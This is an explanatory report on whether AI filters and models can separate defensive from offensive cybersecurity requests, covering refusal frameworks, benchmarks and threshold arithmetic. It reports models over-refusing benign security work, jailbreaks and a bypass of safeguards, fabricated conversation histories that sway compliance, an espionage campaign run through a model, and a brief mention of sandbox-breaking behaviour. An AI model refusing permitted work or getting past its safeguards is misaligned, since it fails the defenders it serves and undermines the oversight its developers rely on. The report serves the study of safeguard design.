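# Can an AI system reliably tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones?

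## What the question asks

People often ask AI models to do work that can protect or harm depending on who uses the result, such as finding flaws in software, studying pathogens, or monitoring a network or a crowd. The companies that build the models have to decide which of this work to allow, and they leave most of those decisions to the models and the automated filters around them. These decisions are difficult because a defender and an attacker can send the same request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Scan this private Python codebase for potential OWASP Top 10 security vulnerabilities". A codebase is the source code of a piece of software, and the OWASP Top 10 is a public list of the most critical security weaknesses in web applications. A company's own engineer might send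 that request before a release, but an intruder who had copied the code from the company's server might send it too, and a correct answer would help either of them.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. An engineer wants a list of vulnerabilities to fix them, while an intruder wants the same list to write exploits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could serve either purpose. Such work is usually called dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls all security capabilities dual-use in its account of the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. If that is right, the label cannot determine which capabilities to permit, and defensive and offensive capabilities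 differ only in degree. A defensive capability is then one whose expected use mainly prevents, detects or limits harm to those it protects, and an offensive capability is one whose expected use mainly inflicts harm, or gains access or control against someone's will.

If an engineer and an intruder send the same request, a filter that receives only the text must treat them alike, so its answer will be wrong for one of them. Better training does not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes them. A developer can give the filter other information, such as who the sender is. Or the developer can stop trying to judge each sender's intent and consider what would happen if everyone who sent the request got an answer.

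### Three meanings of "defensive"

Some of the disagreement about where to draw the line comes from different uses of the word "defensive". It can describe a tool's function (what it does when it runs), the purpose of the person using it, or the net effect of making a capability available. The net effect is whether defenders or attackers gain more once everyone likely to get the capability has it.

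The engineer's scan is defensive by purpose, function and net effect. The engineer means to repair the flaws, the scan finds them without breaking anything, and, as Anthropic notes, the security community has long held that finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than it helps attackers. If an intruder runs the same scan, only the purpose changes. The function stays the same, and so does the net effect of offering scans to the public, because that depends on all the users together. A developer who judges by purpose should therefore refuse the intruder, while one who judges by function or net effect should answer the request.

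Now suppose the engineer also asks for a working exploit for each flaw. This is ordinary professional practice, because an exploit shows that a flaw is real and can later be used to check the repair. The purpose is still defensive, but the request now has an offensive function. Linder and colleagues place it third in a series of four requests: a check for syntax errors, the security scan, the scan with exploits, and a request to find targets on the internet and attack them. They rate the first as contributing almost nothing to an attack and the last as close to fully automating one. They also observe that a request to perform an attack can have defensive value, since defenders test their own systems that way.

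Anthropic decides the exploit case against the engineer. Under its rules for Fable 5, the filters should block exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), even though both are part of security professionals' daily work. According to Anthropic, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. That is mostly a matter of purpose, which the filter cannot check. Anthropic therefore decides by net effect, even though this means blocking honest engineers as well.

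The three meanings can also give different answers when the user and the request stay the same. Suppose the engineer sends the original scan to a much stronger model, which finds flaws that no other available tool can find. The function and purpose are both defensive, but the net effect is now in doubt, because the same answer would show an intruder openings nobody else knows about. The net effect here depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to a person's ability beyond the tools and knowledge already available to that person. Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A model tricked into finding Log4Shell that month, when nothing else could, would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but the same output today gives none because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic therefore aims to block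 Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss and to be more permissive about the rest, so the line between the two moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

The net effect also depends on how a capability is released. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product, Claude Security, in which the company's least restricted model scans code that the customer owns and returns findings with suggested patches. The customer cannot prompt the model directly, so an attacker who wants exploits has much less to work with than in an open conversation, even though the underlying capability is stronger.

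Of the three, net effect is probably what developers and governments care about most, and it is the hardest to observe. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing began giving selected organisations a powerful model for securing their software. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. But when Anthropic (2026) announced a further programme in October, it wrote that finding vulnerabilities had become easier than ever and that cyber risk had still not fallen enough. A count of discoveries is a poor measure of net effect because finding a flaw protects no one until the flaw is patched.

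### A request, a project or a whole capability

The codebase scan is a single request, and most published tests work at that scale. But a request usually belongs to a project, a series of steps toward one aim, and judging the steps separately can make a harmless project look dangerous or a dangerous one look harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists must make by growing the pathogen that the vaccine will protect against. In computer security, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 an espionage campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002, run with the help of its model. Linder and colleagues treat the campaign as a case where each request could look like a small contribution, yet the requests together could make up decisive parts of an attack. They concede that their method, which scores one request at a time on five properties,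 would not catch this by itself.

At the largest scale, the judgement is about a whole capability, and the decision is whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports that the Forum's members are converging on two warning signs: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run an attack from start to finish without human help. OpenAI applied a test of this sort in September 2026, when Astra became the first model it placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model reached that level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them unaided.

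Thresholds like these measure offensive potential, but they do not settle whether a model is defensive on balance. Under the Forum's report, developers weigh the benefit to defenders separately. The two considerations conflicted in June 2026, when a US order restricting foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for everyone. Dozens of security experts and executives objected that the cut-off could slow the people who find and fix flaws, according to *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

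A good answer at one scale does not carry over to another. A system might classify single requests well but miss an attack campaign spread across a thousand of them. A government might judge a capability too dangerous to export even though nearly every user request involving it is harmless.

### Where the judgement happens

The "AI system" doing the judging is in practice several mechanisms, and the large developers use much the same ones. Anthropic lists access controls, classifiers, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI describes model refusals, classifiers and offline detection, with stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk.

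Account checks come before the request and give the system some knowledge of who is asking, which the text of the codebase scan lacks. In OpenAI's comparison of its GPT-5.5 model with and without verified access, a prompt from an ordinary account for a working demonstration of an already published vulnerability can trigger OpenAI's warning about possible cybersecurity risk and an invitation to apply for authorisation. The task was defensive, because the demonstration was meant to confirm a repair in an authorised setting.

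A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that runs beside the model, checks requests and answers, and blocks those in a restricted category. The user may still get an answer after a block. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 (the November 2026 release) stop a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

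In a refusal, the model itself declines all or part of a request because its developer trained it to. A partial refusal can be useful. In the GPT-5.5 example, the model may decline to write the exploit but offer a tool that checks whether the user's software version is affected.

In log review, staff and automated tools search past use for patterns of abuse, and they can connect requests that looked innocent individually. It is the natural place to catch something like GTG-1002, but it happens too late to withhold answers the model has already given.

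Published figures often describe only one of these mechanisms. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Fortune (2026) inferred that Astra still complied with 8.5%. But OpenAI presents the figure as evidence of better model training, and in normal use the classifiers and account limits also apply. The share of disguised attacks that would succeed against the whole system is therefore probably not 8.5%. It could be a good deal lower, but this figure alone doesn't show how much.

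### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a benign request that the system refuses or blocks. A false negative is a harmful request that it allows. Refusing the engineer's scan is a false positive, and answering the intruder's is a false negative.

A system can avoid false negatives by refusing everything, or false positives by answering everything, without telling defence from offence. "Reliably" therefore has to cover both error rates, measured on the same system with the same settings. Astra's 91.5% figure covers attempts to get past the safeguards and doesn't measure how the system treats honest users. OpenAI expected the model to cause defenders more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Fortune gave an example in which someone asks for help finding and patching a flaw, and the model mistakes the request for an attack.

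A drop in blocked requests calls for the same caution. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. That could mean the filter makes fewer mistakes or is simply looser. Anthropic also says the safeguards are as robust as before, and without that claim the drop would show very little. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. Reporting both is the right way to make such a claim, though OpenAI's covers harmful requests in general and not only security work.

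Anthropic defines a false positive for its biology filter as a block on content outside the scope of the filter's rules, and a false negative as a miss on content inside it. Under that definition, a filter whose rules cover penetration testing makes no error when it blocks an authorised penetration tester. Under the definition used in this report, that block is an error because the request was benign. A filter can therefore follow its written rules almost perfectly and still turn away a large share of legitimate defenders. The question in this report's title is whether the rules separate harm from protection, not whether the filter follows them.

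A reliable judge, then, would have to meet these conditions:

1. It allows most of what legitimate defenders send and stops most of what attackers send, with both rates measured on requests that resemble real use.
2. Its decision changes when the substance of a request changes, and stays put when only the wording does.
3. It holds up against people who are trying to fool it with jailbreaks, with cover stories, or by splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces.
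4. Where the text cannot settle the matter, as with the codebase scan, it draws on identity, authorisation or past behaviour, or else follows an openly stated policy about which error to risk.
5. People outside the company that built it can check all of this.

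## Judging a request by its technical content

An intruder who wants help from an AI model can easily claim to be a security engineer. For that reason, Linder and colleagues argue that a refusal policy should be based only on what the requested work would do, not on the user's stated purpose. They developed a framework for this with Irregular, an AI security company.

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* summarizes the framework and motivates it with two requests for the same actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that probably contain passwords, copy those files, and delete the recent activity logs. Only the stated intent differs. Three frontier models refused one request and complied with the other. They should have refused both or neither, depending on whether the actions are harmful enough to refuse.

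That argument is strong when a user states a good purpose, since anyone can type one. It is weaker when a user states a criminal purpose, because hardly anyone falsely claims to be planning a crime. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards for vetted security professionals, still prohibits any request with stated malicious intent. A sensible policy could give almost no weight to stated good purposes while still giving a great deal to stated bad ones.

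One pair of prompts is also weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using three requests about each of 430 vulnerable pieces of software: explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and write a working exploit. It counts the explanations and the less dangerous demonstrations as safe, and everything else as risky. On 50 of the tasks, the request begins with an introduction that presents the user as a student, a member of a security team, a hired tester or someone benchmarking AI models.

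Adding an introduction barely changed the behaviour of three of the five models tested. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra became more likely to help with risky requests, and the share it correctly refused fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

### Five scores for one request

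Under the framework, experts read a request, ignore any stated purpose, and rate it on five dimensions. The cloud-storage request shows how this works.

*Offensive action contribution* is the share of a complete attack that the model would carry out if it complied in full, given the steps that would remain. The experts rated the cloud-storage request's contribution as meaningful because a model that complied would perform core steps of stealing credentials rather than just describe them.

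*Offensive risk* is the harm that could follow if the user intended an attack. It combines severity with likelihood, and raters consider how far the damage could spread, how soon it would come, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely the victim would be to notice. Here the experts rated the risk moderate because stolen credentials and missing logs could lead to further intrusion and serious financial or operational harm.

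*Technical complexity* is the level of expertise in the answer, regardless of the user's skill. The scale has four levels, from a non-expert to an expert with ten or more years in the field. Linder and colleagues rate the cloud-storage request "apprentice" (one to three years of experience) because searching for file names is simple. An earlier essay, Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), explains why complexity should matter. People can easily find undergraduate-level knowledge elsewhere, so refusing to provide it prevents little. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and most people who need it work for known organisations that a developer can check.

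*Defensive benefit* is how much the user's own protection improves if the model does the work. It ranges from negligible, to protection against one narrow weakness, to broad hardening of an organisation's whole network. The experts thought the cloud-storage request had limited defensive benefit because nothing in it is inherently defensive.

*Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often honest users would send this request or a close variant. Refusing a common request inconveniences many people. Rarity is only a weak sign of trouble, because some legitimate tasks are also rare. For example, an administrator may install a new security certificate once during setup and not again until it expires. The experts rated the cloud-storage request as low-frequency because defenders doing routine work seldom search broadly for credentials and then clear the logs.

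### From scores to a decision

Each organisation has to write a rule that turns the five scores into a decision to permit or refuse a request. Linder and colleagues offer several examples without recommending any. The strictest permits a request only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The cloud-storage request fails both conditions, so a model following this rule would refuse it under either wording, which would remove the inconsistency.

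Linder and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the strict rule would block many legitimate and useful requests. For example, they score a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest a configuration with standard protections. They rate its contribution to an attack as almost nothing and its defensive benefit as significant, but its offensive risk as medium. The strict rule therefore excludes it, while both of their looser example policies allow it.

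Looser rules have drawbacks too. The most permissive of the example policies allows a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about traffic to certain addresses outside working hours. That request could come from an administrator running a nightly backup or an intruder hiding a theft. Two people who disagree about how to treat it can use the framework to check whether they scored it differently or want different rules for the same scores, but the framework doesn't make choosing between the policies any easier.

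A developer could try to avoid the scoring by looking up each request in a catalogue of attack techniques. The best known is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Linder and colleagues test this idea with two almost identical requests. The first asks how to make software start automatically when a user logs in to a Windows computer. The second asks how to make it start when a Cisco Meraki device, a piece of network equipment, starts up. ATT&CK classes both as the same technique, and two well-known models that divide an attack into stages each put both requests at the same stage. A policy built on any of these would have to treat the two requests alike.

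The experts gave the two requests the same scores for offensive action contribution and defensive benefit, but they differed on everything else:

| Dimension | Windows computer | Cisco Meraki device |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
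| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

Many ordinary Windows programs start at login, and antivirus software would probably detect an attacker's attempt to do the same. On network devices, detection is weaker, the work takes more skill, and fewer people have an honest reason to ask about it. A catalogue of attack techniques records what attackers do, but not how often honest people do the same thing or how much the resulting harm differs between systems.

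The extra detail is useful only if the rule uses it. Because both requests have negligible defensive benefit, the strict two-dimension rule excludes both, just as a ban on the whole technique would. A developer who wants to help the Windows administrator needs a rule that also uses frequency or complexity.

### Anthropic's four categories

Linder and colleagues start from the individual request. Anthropic, in its rules for Fable 5, starts from types of activity and sorts them in advance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) had spoken of benign, ambiguous and harmful requests. The fuller rules have four categories:

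| Category | Some of the published examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, defence evasion, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Gathering public information about systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
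| Benign | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

Activities fall in the prohibited category because, according to Anthropic, they offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. In the Irregular framework's terms, this is a comparison of offensive risk and contribution with defensive benefit, made once for a whole class of work.

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the items on the prohibited list, including defence evasion and data exfiltration. A team that a bank hires to test its alarms has to try to get past them, and it may also need to find out whether anyone notices data leaving the building. Anthropic prohibits these activities anyway because their potential for harm is so high and because they appear frequently in real attacks. The asymmetry therefore depends on how much each side gains, and defenders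 can lose access to a capability that helps them if it would help attackers much more.

This makes the criterion hard to check. Anthropic gives no figures for either side of the comparison, so an outsider who thinks defence evasion belongs among the high-risk activities can argue from little more than a different impression of who benefits. Anthropic also gives several grounds for prohibition: an activity may have little direct defensive benefit, be overtly criminal, or contribute to a very high degree of harm. Ransomware plausibly meets all three, while defence evasion seems to be prohibited mainly because of the harm.

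Some of the rules separate tasks that belong to the same job. They classify malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to learn how it works) as benign, but they prohibit modifying or debugging malware. An analyst who has to repair a damaged sample before it will run in a laboratory is doing both, and the classifier has to label the work as one or the other.

The two schemes agree about the cloud-storage request. Anthropic prohibits log tampering as part of defence evasion, so the request should fail whatever reason the user gives. They differ more over a plain search for vulnerabilities. Linder and colleagues made their framework independent of what any particular model can do, so that an organisation can decide in advance how to treat work that no model can yet perform. Anthropic's category depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. That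 test is more relevant to real-world harm, but a filter often can't apply it from the request alone. The same scan of the same code might turn up a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few specialists could have found. Nobody can tell which until the model has run the scan, so the filter would have to judge the model's answer as well as the request.

Both schemes also allow rules to depend on who the user is. Linder and colleagues suggest that organisations could set different rules for users with different levels of verification, and Anthropic now lets organisations that pass its checks use other Claude models for exploit development and authorised penetration testing.

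### How far experts agree

Linder and colleagues arrived at their five dimensions by looking for counterexamples. Security experts wrote requests that ranged from benign to malicious, rated them, and searched for pairs with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found such a pair, they worked out what the ratings had missed and added it. They stopped when they found no more obvious counterexamples. This is a sensible way to build a checklist, though Irregular describes the result as a synthesis of expert judgement rather than an objective measurement.

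The experts assigned every score by hand and sometimes disagreed, for example on whether one data-extraction task required an apprentice or a practitioner, the next level up. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective because experts base them on the places where they have worked. Linder and colleagues would prefer to replace these ratings with data on real use. An organisation running the framework at scale would need a classifier to do the scoring, trained on labels like these.

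A few of the published scores are difficult to reconcile. The request to silence alerts for certain traffic has a medium offensive risk on its own. A longer request to set up an intrusion detection system includes a similar instruction, yet the experts rated the whole request as low risk, with almost no contribution to an attack. The surrounding work may make the instruction safer, or the experts may have given one suspicious line less weight because it sat among several harmless ones. Some of the worked examples also use labels for defensive benefit, such as "useful in the periphery", that are missing from the published scale.

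Linder and colleagues recommend combining labels from several raters, but they give no figure for how often the raters agreed. Saebo and colleagues give one for a scale that closely resembles offensive action contribution. The scale has four levels and measures how much more work it would take to turn a correct, minimal demonstration of a flaw into an attack. At level 1, the demonstration only shows that the flaw exists, perhaps by crashing the program. At level 4, it achieves the unauthorised result directly, or would after a trivial change. Three security researchers, with more than five years' experience on average, rated all 430 demonstrations.

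Any two experts chose exactly the same level 52.5% of the time. Their agreement was 0.615 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then drew a line between levels 2 and 3, with safe demonstrations below it and risky ones above. Two experts put the same demonstration on the same side 82.4% of the time, so in roughly one comparison in six, one expert would have allowed what the other would have refused. However well a developer trains a filter, some experts will disagree with it on a fair share of these requests.

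Despite the disagreement, the ratings have some meaning, because Saebo and colleagues also checked them against whether AI models could write working exploits. They tested two models with and without a demonstration of the flaw. With level 4 demonstrations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 15 successes in 27 tasks to 26, and MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26. With level 3 demonstrations, DeepSeek went from 14 successes in 24 tasks to 17, and MiMo went from 11 to 18. The researchers saw a jump in usefulness to an attacker between levels 2 and 3, so they put the line there. The numbers are small, but they are evidence that experts reading only the technical content can identify what would help an attacker. Nobody has published a comparable check of the other four dimensions in the Irregular framework. Defensive benefit would probably be the hardest to test, because it depends on what the defender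 does next.

Five of the seven closed models in the same benchmark refused all 430 demonstrations, including the 157 safer ones that the experts had placed at levels 1 and 2. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at separating safer demonstrations from riskier ones, refusing 4% of the safer group and 13% of the riskier one. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safer demonstrations more often than the riskier ones, at 93.0% and 75.8%. These systems seem to respond to the kind of request, a demonstration of a flaw, and hardly at all to how much the demonstration would help an attacker.

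### What the text of a request leaves out

A request to test a website for flaws can have the same technical content whether the site is a practice exercise or a hospital's booking system. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) therefore object to judging a request by its text alone. They focus on agents, which are models that can act on other computers and can therefore look at a target before deciding whether to help. Under their framework, an agent should always refuse when the target is red, which covers government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, and always help when it is green, which covers obvious practice systems. All other targets are yellow, and the decision depends on context.

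Experiments by Jones and colleagues show that a model can make serious mistakes when it relies on an address. In one test, the target was a bare practice server under the web address of a real organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two of OpenAI's models refused every time, and Sonnet gave the address as a reason. In another test, the researchers placed realistic vulnerable pages inside real production websites from the red group, and Sonnet never refused. Across eight models and 800 attempts, the agent examined its surroundings and then declined, as the researchers wanted, only 18 times. The models are a generation or more old, but the weakness probably isn't specific to them, because reading an address in a prompt is much easier than examining the system behind it.

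The colour scheme has gaps too. Jones and colleagues say that most security work currently falls into the yellow group, where their scheme gives no answer. A red target doesn't prove bad intent, because hospitals and power companies also need people to test their systems. And when an agent inspects a target before deciding, it has already done a little of an attacker's initial reconnaissance. The scheme works better as an addition to content scoring than as a replacement. For example, it could raise a request's offensive risk score once the agent learns that the target is a power station.

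The framework's five dimensions also leave out timing and the user's record, both of which Irregular had proposed considering in a 2024 essay. Irregular suggested treating a request about a newly published flaw more cautiously than the same request about one that most organisations patched years ago. It proposed looking at the user's record because a new user who immediately wants advanced exploitation techniques is more worrying than one with a long history of defensive research. The framework also leaves out the rest of the conversation, so it could miss a campaign like GTG-1002.

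Adding the conversation back creates a different problem, because users can influence what it contains. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 150 real questions from a public security forum, a third of them ambiguous. Three experts had to accept every question and discuss any they disagreed about, so the benchmark probably excludes the most contested cases. With no conversation history, the models complied fully with the ambiguous questions 75.3% of the time. Compliance fell to 57.8% when the same questions followed a fabricated exchange in which the model refused, and rose to 81.0% when they followed one in which it agreed. The technical content was the same in all three conditions, so a system that scored only the content would have given the same answer each time.

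A scripted conversation can also make a model less helpful even if it contains no refusals. In a further test, Yang and colleagues used a scripted dialogue that built up to the request through an explanation, a discussion of feasibility and a limited demonstration, then asked for another version. Someone trying to wear down a model's resistance might proceed this way, but so might someone learning how a flaw works. Full compliance over a mixed set of 75 questions dropped from 74.2% to 57.2%, and some of the new refusals explicitly mentioned the earlier conversation. Compliance also fell on the plainly benign questions, from 199 out of 200 times without the lead-up to 180 with it.

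## Error rates and where the threshold is set

A filter is rarely certain that a request is harmful, so its developer has to decide how much suspicion is enough to block one. Decision theory has a standard way to choose. Suppose the filter can reduce everything it knows about a request to a probability, p, that the request is harmful. Let B be the cost of blocking a benign request and H the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request was benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Allowing is a mistake only if the request was harmful, so its expected cost is p × H. Blocking is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

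p > B / (B + H)

If allowing a harmful request and blocking a benign one are equally bad, the filter should block any request with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. Now suppose, as an invented example, that allowing a harmful request is 10,000 times worse than blocking a benign one. The threshold falls to 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, so the filter should block even a request with a 99.9% chance of being benign.

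H depends on how much the answer adds to what an attacker could already do, and B depends on what happens to the user after a block. When Opus 4.8 answers a request that Fable 5.2's filters have blocked, an honest user loses only the difference between the two models' answers.

Developers can also make false alarms less harmful by filtering in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A simple detector checks the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the detector passed on about 5.5% of requests, but the whole system marked only 0.05% for refusal. The detector can be wrong about nearly everything it passes on, because each mistake uses only a little computing time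 and no user loses an answer.

In practice, developers don't seem to start from estimates of B and H. To compare several versions of their filter, Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off so that each version refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They fixed the number of refusals in advance and accepted whatever misses followed. Setting the cut-off this way still implies some ratio of H to B, though developers don't have to state it.

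### Rare attackers and frequent mistakes

If harmful requests are rare enough, even an accurate filter will mostly block benign requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and a filter catches 99% of those 100. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the benign requests, it blocks about 10,000 benign requests and 99 harmful ones. If it wrongly blocks only 0.1%, it still blocks about 1,000 benign requests.

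| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 99 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 1 |
| Benign requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | About 1% | About 9% |

With the 1% rate, 99 of every 100 people who complain about a block have good reason to, but that alone doesn't show that the developer set the filter badly. The filter blocks about 101 benign requests for each harmful one it stops, so it is worth having if H is more than about 101 times B. It is well worth having if H is 10,000 times B, but the developer would do better to switch it off if H is only 50 times B.

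The base rate in this example is one in 10,000, almost exactly the cut-off for a ratio of 10,000. A developer with no filter would therefore be nearly indifferent between refusing everyone and answering everyone. The filter is valuable because about 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful, compared with roughly one in 990,000 of those it allows.

### When 1,000 people send the same text

Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers all send the codebase scan request in identical words. A rule based only on the text can block everyone, including the 990 defenders, or allow everyone, including the 10 attackers. It can also block requests at random. Blocking 30% of them would turn away about 297 defenders and admit about 7 attackers. The rule's false-positive rate and miss rate on this text add up to 100% whatever share it blocks.

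More training cannot lower that sum, because even a perfect text classifier could learn only that p is exactly 1%. Under the formula, the system then makes whichever mistake does less expected harm, so it blocks everyone if H is more than 99 times B and allows everyone if H is less than that.

More information can divide the group into people who are more and less likely to be attackers. Suppose 900 of the defenders and one of the attackers pass an identity check. Among the people who pass, p falls to about 0.11%, and among the rest it rises to about 9%. If H is 500 times B, the cut-off is about 0.2%, so the filter can answer everyone who passed and block everyone else. It then turns away 90 defenders and admits one attacker. No rule based only on the text could achieve this. If H is 10,000 times B, even the people who passed are too risky to answer, and the check would change the decision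 only if it let through about a tenth as many attackers.

The setting can also help distinguish defensive requests from offensive ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September release, the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic explains that searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique, although some people do it innocently. The type of file therefore changes p, even if the wording of the request stays the same.

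A user's record can also affect which requests a model refuses. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two people can therefore send identical text and get different answers, because one account's past behaviour indicates a higher probability of harm.

### Anthropic's safety margin

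Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely benign, a band it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This follows from the formula whenever H is much larger than B. If H is 10,000 times B, the filter should block every request with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful, even though those below 50% are more likely benign than harmful.

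For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic also sells the underlying model with fewer restrictions as Mythos 5, which it describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An answer from such a model could do more damage if misused, so H is higher and the cut-off should be lower. Anthropic accepted the extra false positives so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available. It applied the same reasoning to biology, where it blocked almost all queries at launch before an August 2026 update cut the number of fallbacks by about 85%.

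The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which make a request look safer to the filter than it is. If the cut-off is right next to the dangerous requests, a slight disguise is enough to get one through, but with a wide margin the same disguise may only unlock tasks that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June was of this minor kind, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

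Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks a reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, so the company reduced missed detections by accepting more false positives. A developer can reduce both only with a classifier that better separates harmful requests from benign ones, or with more information.

Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called the filter's initial settings "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company expected fallbacks on benign requests to decline as it continued testing and improving the filter after launch. By September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. It still chose a wide margin because of the new model's stronger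 cyber capabilities, and the safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

### Refused defenders are a security cost too

A very low cut-off makes sense only if blocking a benign request does little harm. Critics of strict filters can reply that it often does a lot. If the person turned away was about to fix a flaw in a hospital's booking system, the flaw stays open, and B has to include the harm from attacks that exploit it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* acknowledges that the company's system-level safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. It lists incident response among the tasks that get easier for approved defenders once those safeguards are removed, and delay is especially harmful during an incident.

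Raising B raises the cut-off. The next table applies several illustrative ratios to the group of 990 defenders and 10 attackers, where p is 1%.

| H as a multiple of B | Cut-off | Decision for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Block |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Block |
| 100 | 0.99% | Block, barely |
| 50 | 1.96% | Allow |
| 10 | 9.1% | Allow |

A developer who thinks refusing a defender is 200 times as harmful as previously assumed would move from the top row to the row for 50 and answer all 1,000 people instead of none, even though the filter's estimate of p is unchanged.

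OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a version of this argument. OpenAI's tests suggest that current models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets without human help. OpenAI concludes that broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities is generally a net positive for now. In the terms used here, OpenAI believes that (1 − p) × B is larger than p × H for this kind of work as a whole. That can be true even if some requests are well above the cut-off, and OpenAI still prohibits work such as chained exploitation of other people's live systems.

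In the same launch, OpenAI also went in the other direction. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience benign users. Those users can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which lowers B.

The objection is right that B is more than annoyance, but it doesn't establish how large B is. Most refusals probably delay someone's work a little, while a few might leave a serious flaw open for weeks. The harm from helping attackers varies in the same way, because many would-be attackers achieve nothing even with help. Both averages therefore depend heavily on rare cases that are hard to count, and an estimate of the ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The ratio may also change, since OpenAI expects that the defenders' opportunity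 may narrow as offensive capabilities improve, which would raise H and push the cut-off back down.

### The error rates developers publish

The figures that developers published in 2026 often cover only one of the two errors, and they come from very different tests.

| System | Benign requests blocked or flagged | Harmful requests missed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | Not given | 5.2% | Deliberately difficult cases |
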